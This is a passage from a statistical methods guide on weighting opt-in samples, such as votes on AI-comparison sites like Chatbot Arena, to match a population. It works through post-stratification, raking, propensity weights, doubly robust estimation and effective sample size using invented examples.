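The characteristics an analyst needs to record depend on why people take part. *Alternative selection mechanisms in online surveys* (2025) shows this with a simulation based on German data from the European Social Survey, a high-quality face-to-face survey. The researchers built an artificial population with known votes in the 2017 election and drew samples of 1,000 from it under different rules about who takes part. They added up the errors in the vote shares of all the parties and of non-voters.

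Demographic weighting reduced the total error from 15.3 points to between 8 and 9 when only people who spent at least three hours a day online could take part. When only people who had posted about politics could take part, it increased the total error from 22.2 points to 22.5 or 23.1, depending on the method. Adding life satisfaction, trust in other people and closeness to a party to the weighting reduced that error to 16.9 or 13.4 points.

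Interest in AI probably draws visitors to a site that compares AI models, just as interest in politics leads people to post about it. The most promising extra characteristic to weight on is therefore how often someone uses AI. This is almost certainly related to taking part, and an analyst can check whether it is also related to preference by asking volunteers how often they use AI and comparing the votes of each group. Suppose that 90% of the 1,000 volunteers use AI every week, compared with 40% of the population, and that 66% of weekly users prefer A, compared with 46% of everyone else. Weighting on AI use alone would lower A's share from 64% to 54%, nearly as large a change as weighting on age produced. If younger people use AI more, the two corrections would overlap, so the analyst can't simply add them.

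Technical background is a second candidate. Vehovar and Čehovin found that members of both Slovenian panels were more proficient with technology than respondents to traditional surveys, and programmers may well want different answers from other people, at least about code. They also found that panel members were more politically active and further to the left. Politics is worth recording too, especially for prompts on contested subjects, because Ali and colleagues found that models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings differ measurably. Age also belongs on the list because model rankings differ between age groups.

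Adding variables reduces precision, though often only slightly. In Pew's study, the four political variables never increased the average margin of error by more than 0.2 points. For a volunteer site, the longer questionnaire may be a bigger problem, because visitors can simply leave.

The right list of characteristics can also change over time. In *The Utility of a Random Forest Propensity Adjustment in Recurring Hybrid Probability-Nonprobability*, Jackson, Hasanbasri and colleagues (2022) studied an annual poll about newspapers in a large US city, which combined opt-in volunteers with a random sample. In 2020 the combined sample showed sharp rises in readership, while the random sample generally showed smaller ones. The instructions to the companies supplying volunteers hadn't changed, but readers of one newspaper had become more likely to be among the volunteers, even after allowing for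 demographics. A weighting method that drew on most of the questionnaire brought the estimates much closer to the random sample's, but made them less precise, as if the number of equally weighted interviews had dropped from 1,528 to 1,134. A site that compares AI models could see a similar shift after a burst of press coverage, so its operators should repeat the check with each new batch of votes.

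### Where the population figures come from

A census or large government survey usually supplies the population figures for age, sex, education and region. Mercer and colleagues used the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They took voter registration figures from a supplement to another government survey, the Current Population Survey. No federal survey covers party, ideology or religion, so for those they used the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey, and Pew's own studies.

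Raking needs only the total for each characteristic, and these totals can come from different surveys. Matching and propensity weighting need individual records that contain every characteristic. To get these records, the Pew team combined nine surveys and used a statistical model to fill in answers to the questions missing from each survey. For example, the model estimated the party of each person in the American Community Survey from what the surveys had in common. The results differed from the original surveys by an average of 2 points within demographic groups.

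Official statistics rarely cover how often people use AI in the form an analyst needs. Jackson and colleagues had the same problem with visits to a newspaper's website. They weighted their random sample to official figures on age, education and other demographics, then used it to estimate website visits in the population. A developer could do the same by adding a question on AI use to a survey of randomly chosen adults. With 600 respondents, the estimate would have a margin of error of at least 4 points. In the example above, where weekly users and others differ by 20 points in their preference for A, an error of 4 points in the population estimate would shift the result by only 0.8 points.

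Outdated figures are a greater risk. Mercer and colleagues warn that old figures for party affiliation can hide real changes in opinion, and AI use can change faster than party affiliation. If the share of weekly users has risen from 40% to 55% since the reference survey, the weighted result will be 3 points off.

The volunteers and the reference sample must also have answered the same question. The share of conservatives was 32% in the General Social Survey and 35% in the Pew team's combined dataset. The team couldn't identify the cause, but noted that the General Social Survey offers seven answers on a card in a face-to-face interview, while Pew's surveys offered five over the telephone. A question about AI use is even more open to interpretation, since some people will count the summaries at the top of search results and others won't. The best remedy is to choose the reference survey first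 and copy its wording exactly. If the volunteers have already voted, the analyst can merge categories until the two versions match, for example by combining "daily" and "several times a week" into "at least weekly", though this loses some detail.

### Raters who decline to answer

Volunteers often leave personal questions blank. In one opt-in dataset that Brown and colleagues used, 214 of about 1,080 raters were missing education data, though only 34 were missing gender. Dropping everyone with missing education data would discard a fifth of the raters, and would introduce a new bias if people who keep their education private judge texts differently.

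A simple alternative is to weight raters with missing answers on the characteristics they did report. The Norwegian Citizen Panel (2025) survey does this for people who don't state their education, who numbered 116 in one round. The analyst can also estimate the missing answer from the person's other answers, as the Pew team did when it combined surveys. This works best when the other answers are informative, but a rater who skips one question may well have skipped several.

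Jackson and colleagues instead treated "missing" as a separate category. This requires the reference sample to have missing answers too, and for them to mean the same thing in both samples. In their 2020 data, they did not mean the same thing. People who withheld their income came disproportionately from the random sample, while people with no education on record came almost entirely from the volunteers. The random sample included telephone interviews and the volunteers answered online, so the difference may be due more to how the questions were asked than to who answered them.

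## Computing the weights

Once an analyst has chosen the characteristics and found population figures for them, computing the weights is mostly arithmetic. The method depends largely on the form of the figures.

### Post-stratification

Let $P_s$ be stratum $s$'s share of the population and $S_s$ its share of the sample. Every rater in the stratum receives the weight

$$w_s = \frac{P_s}{S_s}$$

In the invented sample, this rule gave each volunteer under 35 a weight of 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5 and each older volunteer a weight of 0.60 / 0.20 = 3.

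These weights correct the age mix but make the sample less representative in education. Suppose that only 35% of the population have a degree. Among the volunteers, 75% of the older people have one, compared with 62.5% of the younger people, so giving older people more weight raises graduates' share of the sample from 65% to 70%. If a census table gives the population share of each of the four combinations of age and education, the analyst can correct both characteristics at once by post-stratifying on those combinations.

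| Stratum | Share of sample | Share of population | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 35, degree | 50% | 18% | 0.36 |
| Under 35, no degree | 30% | 22% | 0.73 |
| 35 or over, degree | 15% | 17% | 1.13 |
| 35 or over, no degree | 5% | 43% | 8.60 |

Each new characteristic multiplies the number of strata, so even a very large sample can leave some empty. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) had this problem. In each dilemma, visitors to its website chose between two outcomes for a self-driving car with failed brakes, such as killing three passengers or three pedestrians. The site collected nearly 40 million decisions, and 492,921 visitors also filled in an optional survey about themselves.

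For the American visitors who took the survey, the team formed 300 strata from six age bands, two genders, five income levels and five levels of education. It calculated each stratum's weight by dividing its population share, taken from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, by its sample share. The team dropped the 20 strata that had no respondents, which together made up a little under 4% of the population.

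Of the nine preferences that Awad and colleagues measured, only the one for sparing pedestrians over passengers changed much after weighting, and the five strongest stayed in the same order. The respondents were younger and more often male than the population, but the team found no sizeable effect of age, gender, education, income, politics or religion on any of the nine preferences.

They kept the unweighted results as their main findings. Weighting the whole dataset would have required similar population data for 129 more countries and the assumption that participation was ignorable. They suggested that their respondents could represent technology enthusiasts, who are likely to adopt self-driving cars early. Choosing a target population to fit the sample removes the need for weights, but the match between the two is hard to check. As the team acknowledged, it would mean accepting that 28%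 of these enthusiasts are women.

### Raking

Often no table gives the population share of every combination of traits. The analyst may know that 40% of the population are under 35 and that 35% have a degree, but not how many people under 35 have a degree. Raking needs only these two totals. It post-stratifies on age, then post-stratifies the result on education, and repeats both steps until the weighted data match both totals.

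| Step | Under 35, degree | Under 35, no degree | 35 or over, degree | 35 or over, no degree | Total under 35 | Total with a degree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volunteers | 500 | 300 | 150 | 50 | 80% | 65% |
| Adjust to age | 250 | 150 | 450 | 150 | 40% | 70% |
| Adjust to education | 125 | 325 | 225 | 325 | 45% | 35% |
| Adjust to age again | 111 | 289 | 245 | 355 | 40% | 35.7% |
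| Final totals | 109 | 291 | 241 | 359 | 40% | 35% |
| Final weight | 0.22 | 0.97 | 1.61 | 7.18 | | |

The first adjustment multiplies the younger groups by 0.5 and the older ones by 3. Graduates now total 700, twice the target of 350, so the second adjustment halves them and multiplies non-graduates by 650/300, or about 2.17. The age totals are then off target again, but by much less than they were originally, and each further round leaves a smaller error. Each group's weight is its final total divided by its number of volunteers. The 50 older volunteers without a degree now count as 359 people, so the result depends heavily on them.

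Many sets of weights would meet the two totals. Barratt, Angeris and Boyd (2020), in *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting*, explain that raking finds the most even set, in the sense that it minimises

$$\sum_i w_i \log w_i$$

among all weights that add up to 1 and match the targets. They also show that the procedure is certain to converge. Their own software solves the same problem with extra conditions, for example that no one's weight may be more than twice the average. In the invented sample, that limit would make the age target unreachable, because 200 older volunteers could then supply at most 40% of the total weight and the target is 60%. The analyst would have to accept a sample that is still too young.

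Raking preserves one feature of the volunteer sample, the odds ratio between age and education. To calculate it, multiply the number of younger graduates by the number of older non-graduates, and divide by the product of the other two groups:

$$\frac{500 \times 50}{300 \times 150} \approx 0.56$$

Each adjustment multiplies one number in the numerator and one in the denominator by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 0.56. A ratio below 1 means that the older people in the sample are more likely to have a degree than the younger ones. After raking, 40% of the older group and 27% of the younger group have a degree.

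If the population has a different odds ratio, raking matches both totals but gets the combinations wrong. In the census table above, the ratio is about 2.1, because 45% of younger people have a degree and only 28% of older people do. Whether this error affects the result depends on how the groups voted. Suppose the four groups voted as follows, consistent with 70% support for A among all the younger volunteers and 40% among all the older ones.

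| Stratum | Share after raking | Share of population | Prefer A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 35, degree | 10.9% | 18% | 76% |
| Under 35, no degree | 29.1% | 22% | 60% |
| 35 or over, degree | 24.1% | 17% | 36% |
| 35 or over, no degree | 35.9% | 43% | 52% |

Raking puts A's share at 53.1%, while the true population shares put it at 55.4%. Raking makes two groups' shares 7.1 percentage points too low and the other two 7.1 points too high. Among younger people, support for A is 16 points higher for graduates than for non-graduates, and among older people it is 16 points lower. These gaps differ by 32 points, and 7.1% of that difference is the 2.3-point error in A's share. If a degree shifted people's votes by the same amount at every age, the errors would cancel and raking would give the right overall figure.

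Raked weights are less reliable for subgroups. For people under 35, they give A 64.4%, while the correct weights give 67.2%. This error would remain even if a degree had the same effect at every age. Sarig and colleagues therefore advise against using raked weights to study a subgroup such as young adults when the full table is available. A compromise is to treat an important combination of characteristics as a single one, for example by raking on age-by-education groups and on region.

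### KorNAT's shortcut

*KorNAT* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler calculation to weight answers from 6,174 South Koreans, collected to test how well language models match Korean opinion on 4,000 questions about social issues. Each question received an average of 219 answers on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". People aged 60 and above make up 19.96% of the population but were only 11.47% of the respondents, so weighting by age alone would give each of them a weight of about 1.74.

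For each group defined by age and gender, the team multiplied two ratios. The first was the group's share of the population divided by its share of the respondents. The second was the number of respondents in the group divided by the number who had answered the question. The group's number of respondents cancels, so the weight is proportional to the group's population share divided by its number of answers. This is ordinary post-stratification, carried out separately for each question.

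Lee and colleagues then multiplied this weight by similar ratios for education, region and income. They applied each ratio once, whereas raking would check the totals and repeat the adjustments. Applying each ratio once gives the right totals if the characteristics are unrelated in the sample, but otherwise the totals can be wrong. In the invented sample, the ratios are 0.5 for people under 35 and 3 for older people, and 0.54 for people with a degree and 1.86 for those without. When these are multiplied, people under 35 have 44% of the total weight instead of 40%, and graduates have 40% instead of 35%. Repeating the adjustments removes these errors and takes almost no computation.

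The weights made little difference to the models' scores on KorNAT. A model's score on a question is the share of Koreans who gave the same answer as the model. None of the seven models' average scores moved by more than 0.004, and Google's PaLM 2 stayed in first place at about 0.33. The highest possible score, which a model would get by always giving the most popular answer, rose from 0.421 to 0.450. Part of that rise may be noise, because uneven weights make the shares less stable, and the largest of five unstable shares tends to be an overestimate.

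### Inverse-probability weighting

Inverse-probability weighting gives each volunteer a weight of one divided by their chance of taking part, as a statistical office does with people it has selected at random. For a volunteer site, the analyst has to estimate these chances using a reference sample.

The usual procedure is to stack the two samples in one file, mark each row as a volunteer or a member of the reference sample, and fit a model that predicts the mark from the recorded characteristics. Let $p$ be the predicted probability that a row is a volunteer. The weight is then

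$$w = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \text{reference weight}$$

where the reference weight is the number of people whom a similar member of the reference sample represents.

Suppose the reference sample contains 400 adults under 35 and 600 older adults, all with the same reference weight, which we can set to 1. The stacked file then has 1,200 younger people, of whom 800 are volunteers, so $p$ is 2/3 and the weight is 0.5. It has 800 older people, of whom 200 are volunteers, so $p$ is 1/4 and the weight is 3. These are the post-stratification weights. Wu shows that the two methods give the same weights whenever the characteristics are categories and each combination of categories has its own chance of taking part.

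The formula uses $(1-p)/p$ instead of $1/p$ because $p$ describes the stacked file and not the population. Weights of $1/p$ would be 1.5 and 4, which would leave younger people with 60% of the total weight. To see why the correct formula works, consider everyone in the population with characteristics $x$. Let $\pi$ be their chance of volunteering and $\rho$ their chance of being in the reference sample. The file contains volunteers and reference members of this kind in the ratio $\pi$ to $\rho$, so

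$$\frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{\rho}{\pi}$$

The reference weight is $1/\rho$. Multiplying by it cancels $\rho$ and leaves $1/\pi$, which is the weight that the analyst wants.

The reference weight matters when a survey has deliberately recruited too many people from one group. If the 1,000 adults were 200 younger people with a reference weight of 2 and 800 older people with a reference weight of 0.75, $(1-p)/p$ would be 0.25 for younger volunteers and 4 for older ones. Multiplying these values by the reference weights gives 0.5 and 3 again.

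A volunteer has no reference weight, so the analyst has to estimate one from reference members with the same characteristics. In *Comments on "Exchangeability assumption in propensity-score based adjustment methods"*, Kim and Kwon (2024) point out that one published method averages these members' chances of selection and inverts the result, when it should average their weights. If half of the matching members have a weight of 100 and half a weight of 300, the correct figure is 200, but the published method gives 150. Kim and Kwon also add 1 to the formula to allow for people who could be in both samples.

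Wu prefers to use the reference sample only to estimate how many people of each kind the population contains, and then to adjust the participation model until the predicted numbers of volunteers match the actual ones. This avoids predicting membership of the stacked file. In a population of a million adults, 400,000 would be under 35. The 800 volunteers under 35 are 0.2% of that group, and the 200 older volunteers are about 0.033% of the other 600,000. The weights are the inverses of these rates, 500 and 3,000, which are in the same ratio as 0.5 and 3.

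These disagreements probably matter little for a public website. Kim and Kwon simulated a population of 5,000 and compared six ways of estimating the weights, using a reference sample of 250. With 250 volunteers, all six reduced the typical error from 5.9 percentage points to between 2.8 and 2.9. The methods differed clearly only when half the population had volunteered, with errors ranging from 1.2 to 2.5 points. The simulation favoured all six methods, because taking part depended only on a characteristic the analyst had recorded.

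### Many variables, and the *balance* package

A participation model becomes useful when there are too many combinations of characteristics to treat separately. Ten characteristics with four categories each produce more than a million strata, most of them empty in any realistic sample. A logistic regression, which is the usual model, needs only 31 coefficients:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots$$

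Each $x$ is a characteristic, or a marker for one of its categories, and each $\beta$ measures how strongly that $x$ is related to volunteering. The model can use age in years or hours of AI use per week directly, so the analyst doesn't have to divide them into groups.

The saving comes from assuming that each characteristic has the same effect regardless of the others. Raking makes a similar assumption. It gives the weights that result from treating a person's chance of taking part as an age factor multiplied by an education factor, with the factors chosen so that the weighted totals match the population totals. In the invented sample, the raked weights imply that graduates are about 4.5 times as likely to volunteer as non-graduates of the same age. According to the census table, the true ratio is about 2 among younger people and 7.6 among older people, which is why raking got the combinations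 wrong. A regression can include an extra term for older graduates, but the analyst needs enough data to estimate it.

*balance*, the package from Meta that Sarig and colleagues describe, carries out all of these methods in the programming language Python. An analyst loads a sample and a target population, compares them, computes the weights and then compares them again. For each characteristic, the package reports the difference between the sample average and the population average, divided by the standard deviation in the population. For the share of people under 35 in the invented sample, this is

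$$\frac{|0.80 - 0.40|}{\sqrt{0.40 \times 0.60}} \approx 0.82$$

Weighting on age reduces the figure for age to zero but raises the figure for education from 0.63 to 0.73. An analyst who checked only the characteristic used for weighting would miss the increase, so it is worth comparing the samples on every characteristic that both record.

The package's inverse-probability method uses a form of logistic regression called LASSO, which shrinks weak coefficients and sets some of them to zero. This keeps the weights from varying too much when there are many characteristics. But LASSO keeps any characteristic that predicts taking part, even if it is unrelated to the votes, so Sarig and colleagues advise removing the unrelated ones by hand. The package can also trim extreme weights automatically.

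A badly specified model can also leave the weighted sample unbalanced. The package therefore offers the covariate balancing propensity score, which chooses the coefficients partly to make the weighted averages match the population's. Sarig and colleagues describe more flexible tree-based models, such as random forests, as a good alternative to logistic regression, but Wu warns against applying them to the stacked file without proof that they recover the right chances. The before-and-after comparison can catch some failures with either kind of model, but only for recorded characteristics.

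Analysts often combine methods. *Appendix A*, the methodology appendix to a survey of Americans' opinions about AI, describes how the survey's researchers combined the respondents with a file representing the population. They used logistic regression on age, gender, race, education and region to predict whether each person came from the survey or the population file. They then sorted people into ten groups by predicted probability and post-stratified on those groups. Finally, they adjusted the weights to match the 2016 presidential vote and combinations of gender, age, race and education. Wu recommends grouping people this way when some predicted probabilities are very small, because dividing by a tiny and uncertain number can produce huge weights.

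In *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys*, Sen and Lahiri (2024) applied Wu's preferred approach to the three opt-in samples from Pew's 2023 comparison. They had to estimate the error from insincere answers separately and subtract it.

### Doubly robust estimation

Inverse-probability weighting gives a biased result if the participation model is wrong. Adding a second model that predicts preferences from the same characteristics gives some protection. Any reasonable prediction model will do, and multilevel regression with post-stratification is a more elaborate way to use one.

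Let $\hat m(x)$ be the predicted probability that a person with characteristics $x$ prefers answer A. Let $w_i$ be volunteer $i$'s inverse-probability weight and $d_j$ the reference weight of person $j$ in the reference sample. The doubly robust estimate, in the version that Wu recommends, is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{vol}} w_i \left(y_i - \hat m(x_i)\right)}{\sum_{i \in \text{vol}} w_i} + \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{ref}} d_j\, \hat m(x_j)}{\sum_{j \in \text{ref}} d_j}$$

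The right-hand term is the average predicted preference across the reference sample. The left-hand term corrects this average by the weighted prediction error among the volunteers.

If the preference model is right, its errors average to zero among volunteers of every kind. The prediction is then correct, and the correction is zero on average whatever the weights are. If the participation model is right, the weighted volunteers resemble the population, so the preference model's average error among them is also its average error in the population. Adding that error to the prediction gives the correct figure, even if the preference model is wrong.

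In the invented sample, a correct preference model predicts 70% for younger people and 40% for older people, and the correct weights are 0.5 and 3 respectively. Suppose a wrong preference model predicts 60% for everyone, and a wrong participation model gives everyone a weight of 1.

| | Correct weights | Wrong weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct preference model | 52% + 0 = 52% | 52% + 0 = 52% |
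| Wrong preference model | 60% − 8 = 52% | 60% + 4 = 64% |

The estimate is wrong only when both models are wrong, and in this case it returns to the raw figure of 64%. The analyst doesn't need to know which model is right.

The protection is narrower than the name suggests. Both models assume ignorable participation, so both can fail if volunteers differ from other people in ways that nobody recorded. In practice, both models are likely to be somewhat wrong, and the guarantee does not cover that case. The method also needs a new preference model for every question, so it suits a few important estimates, such as which of two AI models the public prefers, better than thousands of separate prompts.

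### Weights for the pairs that were shown

Chatbot leaderboards also use inverse-probability weights, but for a different purpose. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site that more often shows pairs of models with similar performance, because those pairs need more votes to separate. In one set of results, GPT-4 Turbo had 3,053 comparisons with Claude 2.1 but only 106 with Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.

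To remove this imbalance, Chiang and colleagues multiply each vote's term in the Bradley–Terry fit by

$$\frac{1}{P(\text{pair shown})}$$

so that every pair has the same total influence. If the site's chances of showing each pair match those counts, a vote between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 7B counts about 29 times as much as one between GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1. The site knows the chances because it sets them, so it doesn't need a reference sample.

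The mix of pairs affects the scores as well as their precision, because the Bradley–Terry model doesn't describe people's choices perfectly. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from the site and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts. They attribute this to people judging near-copies on the few details that differ. A leaderboard that shows many such pairs will therefore produce different scores from one that shows few.

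The mix also reflects commercial and practical decisions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the site's rankings, notes that the Bradley–Terry model assumes unbiased sampling of comparisons. LMArena, the company that now runs the site, explained in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. LMArena has since released its ranking software, which includes reweighting for models with fewer comparisons.

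Other platforms have to estimate the chances. In *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026) studied purchases from an online wine shop, where customers can only compare wines they have come across. They assumed that the chance of observing a comparison is the product of the two wines' chances of being noticed. If customers notice one wine 50% of the time and two others 10% of the time each, a comparison of the first wine with either of the others has a 5% chance of being observed and gets a weight of 20, while a comparison of the other two has a 1% chance and gets a weight of 100.

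Pair weights leave the make-up of the voters unchanged. If people under 35 cast 80% of the votes on every pair, they still have 80% of the influence after the correction. To correct for both who voted and what they saw, an analyst can give each comparison the weight

$$\frac{w_i}{N_i \times P(\text{pair shown})}$$

where $w_i$ is the rater's own weight and $N_i$ the number of comparisons they made. An older volunteer with a weight of 3 who made ten comparisons would contribute 6 for a pair that the site shows 5% of the time, and 30 for a pair that it shows 1% of the time. This assumes that the site chooses pairs without regard to who is voting.

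Outside researchers often can't compute the part of this weight that depends on the voter. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) weights Arena votes by how rarely each pair appears, but notes that the dataset does not identify voters and that one person may have cast many votes. Chiang and colleagues, who ran the site, had user identifiers and could count about 90,000 users behind their first 240,000 votes. To weight those users to a population, they would still have needed to ask them about their age, education or use of AI.

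## Groups with few or no contributors

In the invented sample, raking on age and degree gives the 50 older volunteers without a degree 36% of the total weight. If ten of them had switched from answer A to answer B, the raw figure for A would have fallen by 1 percentage point and the weighted figure by 7. Giving so much weight to so few people makes the result fragile, and weighting cannot represent a group that has no volunteers.

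### Effective sample size

Survey statisticians usually measure the loss of precision with a formula from Leslie Kish. Suppose that every vote $y_i$ has the same variance $\sigma^2$, that the votes are uncorrelated and that the weights are fixed numbers. Multiplying a vote by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, so

$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}_w) = \text{Var}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right) = \sigma^2 \, \frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}$$

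An equally weighted sample of $n_{\text{eff}}$ people would have a variance of $\sigma^2 / n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Weighting by age gives 800 volunteers a weight of 0.5 and 200 a weight of 3. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 800 × 0.25 + 200 × 9 = 2,000, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,000 = 500. More detailed weights reduce it further.

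| Weights | Largest weight | Effective sample size | Margin of error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1,000 | 3.1 |
| Age | 3 | 500 | 4.4 |
| Raking on age and degree | 7.18 | 306 | 5.6 |
| All four combinations | 8.60 | 243 | 6.3 |

Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the votes, and Sarig and colleagues point out that he called such weights "haphazard". Weights that correct a bias are always related to the votes, so the formula is only an approximation here. It can overstate the loss, because weighting to fixed population shares removes some chance variation. For the age weights, using each age group's own variance only reduces the margin from 4.4 points to 4.3.

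A result can be inaccurate even when the effective sample size is large. In a simulated survey of 1,000 people that Sarig and colleagues use to demonstrate their software, the effective sample size after weighting is 527. Weighting reduces the error in the average happiness score from 7.7 points to 2.9, but the confidence interval of 52.2 to 54.6 still excludes the true average of 56.3.

The bogus answers that Pew Research Center warns about also distort the results more in groups with few contributors. Suppose ten careless visitors to the invented site tick the boxes for "35 or over" and "no degree". They are 1% of the volunteers but a sixth of that group, so they carry about 6% of the weight in the raked result.

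### Many comparisons from one rater

Kish's formula also assumes uncorrelated votes, and two votes by the same person are usually correlated. Someone who likes long answers will tend to choose them on every prompt. If each of $n$ raters makes $N$ comparisons, and any two comparisons by one rater have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of independent votes that would give the same precision is

$$\frac{nN}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

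Suppose the 50 older non-graduates each make 20 comparisons between models X and Y, and the correlation between votes by the same person is 0.3. Their 1,000 votes carry as much information as about 149 independent votes. More votes from the same 50 people could not raise that figure above 50 / 0.3, or about 167. Recruiting another 50 people like them, with 20 comparisons each, would double both figures.

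Kish's formula overstates the effective sample size when an analyst applies it to rows of data instead of people. If 1,000 volunteers each made 20 comparisons, applying the formula to the rows would give an effective size of 10,000 for the age weights. Applying it to people, with one weight per rater, gives 500. The lower figure is cautious, since 20 comparisons reveal more about a person than one does.

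A bootstrap by rater handles both the correlation and the uneven weights. The analyst draws 1,000 raters at random from the list of 1,000, allowing repeats, and includes all of a rater's comparisons each time that rater is drawn. The analyst then computes new weights for this sample and a new weighted share for A. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the confidence interval. Drawing individual comparisons instead would treat each rater's votes as independent and make the interval too narrow.

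Recomputing the weights for each bootstrap sample matters because, as Sarig and colleagues note, the standard variance formula treats the weights as known when the analyst has estimated them. The bootstrap also reveals strata with too few raters. A stratum with three raters will be missing from about 5% of the bootstrap samples, and a stratum with one rater from about 37%. The weights can't be computed for those samples, so the analyst should merge the stratum with another before starting the bootstrap.

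### Trimming the largest weights

The simplest remedy for a group with few contributors is trimming, which means reducing any weight above a chosen limit to that limit. If the analyst cuts the weight of the 50 older non-graduates from 7.18 to 4, the effective sample size rises from 306 to about 474. But the group's share of the total weight falls from 36% to 24%, and the weighted sample no longer matches the population. People under 35 make up 48% of the weighted sample instead of 40%, and graduates make up 42% instead of 35%.

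Mean squared error, the square of the bias plus the variance, puts the gain and the cost on one scale. The bias from trimming is the cut in the group's share multiplied by the gap between the group's support for A and everyone else's. Here the share falls by 12.1 percentage points. The gain in effective size reduces the standard error, the typical size of chance variation, from 2.9 points to 2.3. Trimming therefore pays as long as

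$$(0.121 \times \text{gap})^2 < 0.029^2 - 0.023^2$$

With unrounded figures, trimming is worthwhile if the gap between older non-graduates and everyone else is below about 14 points. In the invented votes, 52% of older non-graduates prefer A, compared with a weighted average of 53.7% for everyone else, a gap of 1.7 points. Trimming moves A's share by only 0.2 points.

The analyst has to estimate the gap from the same 50 people, so the estimate's margin of error is also about 14 points. One set of weights has to serve every prompt, so it makes sense to look at the group's votes on many prompts before choosing a limit. The best limit also depends on the size of the sample, and one that suits a small study can do harm in a large one. With 100,000 volunteers in the same proportions, chance variation would be a tenth as large, and trimming would help only if the gap were below 1.4 points.

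The *balance* package can limit the design effect, which is the actual sample size divided by the effective sample size. If the analyst sets a maximum of 2, the software tries ten versions of its participation model that stay within that limit and keeps the one that brings the sample closest to the population.

### Merging strata and penalising uneven weights

Merging a thin stratum with a larger one also evens out the weights. The invented votes show that the obvious merge, of older non-graduates with older graduates, can be the wrong choice. The table uses the census shares, which give a correct figure of 55.4% for A.

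| Strata | Effective sample size | A's share | Typical error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four separate | 243 | 55.4% | 3.2 |
| Older graduates and older non-graduates merged | 494 | 50.9% | 5.0 |
| Younger and older non-graduates merged | 683 | 58.1% | 3.3 |

Merging the two older groups doubles the effective size but makes the result worse. Three quarters of the older volunteers are graduates, whose support for A is 16 points lower than that of older non-graduates. The two groups of non-graduates differ by only 8 points, so merging them distorts the result less. The analyst should merge a group that has few contributors with the group that votes most like it, judging similarity from many prompts for the same reason as before.

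Barratt and colleagues turn the trade-off into a single optimisation problem. Their method chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\ell(f, f^{\text{des}}) + \lambda\, r(w)$$

The first term measures how far the weighted sample's characteristics $f$ are from the target figures $f^{\text{des}}$. The second measures how uneven the weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly that unevenness is penalized. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, the weighted sample matches the targets as closely as possible, and when $\lambda$ is very large, the weights become equal.

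For the age weights, one simple version chooses $t$, the share of total weight that goes to people aged 35 or over, to minimise $(t - 0.60)^2 + \lambda D$, where $D$ is the design effect. At $\lambda = 0.04$, the best value of $t$ is 52%. The effective size rises from 500 to 610, but A's share moves from 52% to 54.4%, and the typical error grows from 2.2 points to 3.1. The penalty is too strong for these data because the two age groups disagree by 30 points.

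Barratt and colleagues also let the analyst specify a range for each target instead of an exact figure. A range is easier to interpret than $\lambda$. If the older group's share may be anywhere from 55% to 65%, the most even weights put it at 55%, with an effective size of 566. The resulting bias is at most the tolerance times the gap in votes, here 5% of 30 points, or 1.5 points.

All of these methods rely on the information already in the sample, but recruiting more people from the thin group adds to it. Adding 100 older non-graduates to the invented sample would raise the effective size under the census weights from 243 to 606. Adding 1,000 volunteers in the existing proportions would raise it only to 486. For a survey in July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) selected some of its Asian panel members with certainty, then adjusted the weights for their higher chance of selection. A volunteer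 site can't select its visitors, but it can advertise through unions, libraries or pensioners' groups. Where recruiting is impossible, multilevel regression with post-stratification can help.

### Strata with nobody in them

Post-stratification can't weight an empty stratum, because it would have to divide by a sample share of zero. Raking can hide the problem, because it uses only the separate totals for age and education. Suppose none of the 500 younger graduates had taken part. Raking the remaining 500 volunteers would still produce a sample with 40% under 35 and 35% with a degree, by giving all the weight for people under 35 to non-graduates. The totals would match even though 18% of the population was missing from the sample, and A's estimated share would be 49.6% instead of 55.4%.

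The analyst should therefore check every important combination of characteristics against a census table or reference sample rather than guess which groups are missing. In *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, a 2026 study of disaster surveys, researchers asked a language model which groups an online sample would underrepresent after a hurricane in Florida. The correlation between its ranking and the real gaps was only 0.12. The model ranked Black respondents as the most underrepresented group, although their share of the sample was within one percentage point of their share of the population. It also did not predict that people with disabilities would be heavily overrepresented.

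Some strata are empty by chance. If one visitor in 1,000 belongs to a group, a sample of 1,000 will miss that group 37% of the time, but a larger sample will probably include it. Other strata stay empty however large the sample because overlap fails, as it does for people who never go online.

In either case the analyst has to make an assumption about the missing people or accept a weaker conclusion. Suppose the 50 older non-graduates had not volunteered, leaving 43% of the population unrepresented. The correct figure for A would still be 55.4%.

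| Approach | What it assumes about the missing group | A's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merge with older graduates | They vote like older graduates | 48.5% |
| Extrapolate from a model | A degree changes votes by the same amount at every age | 41.6% |
| Claim only the other three groups | Nothing | 57.9% of those groups |
| Report bounds | Nothing | 33.0% to 76.0% |

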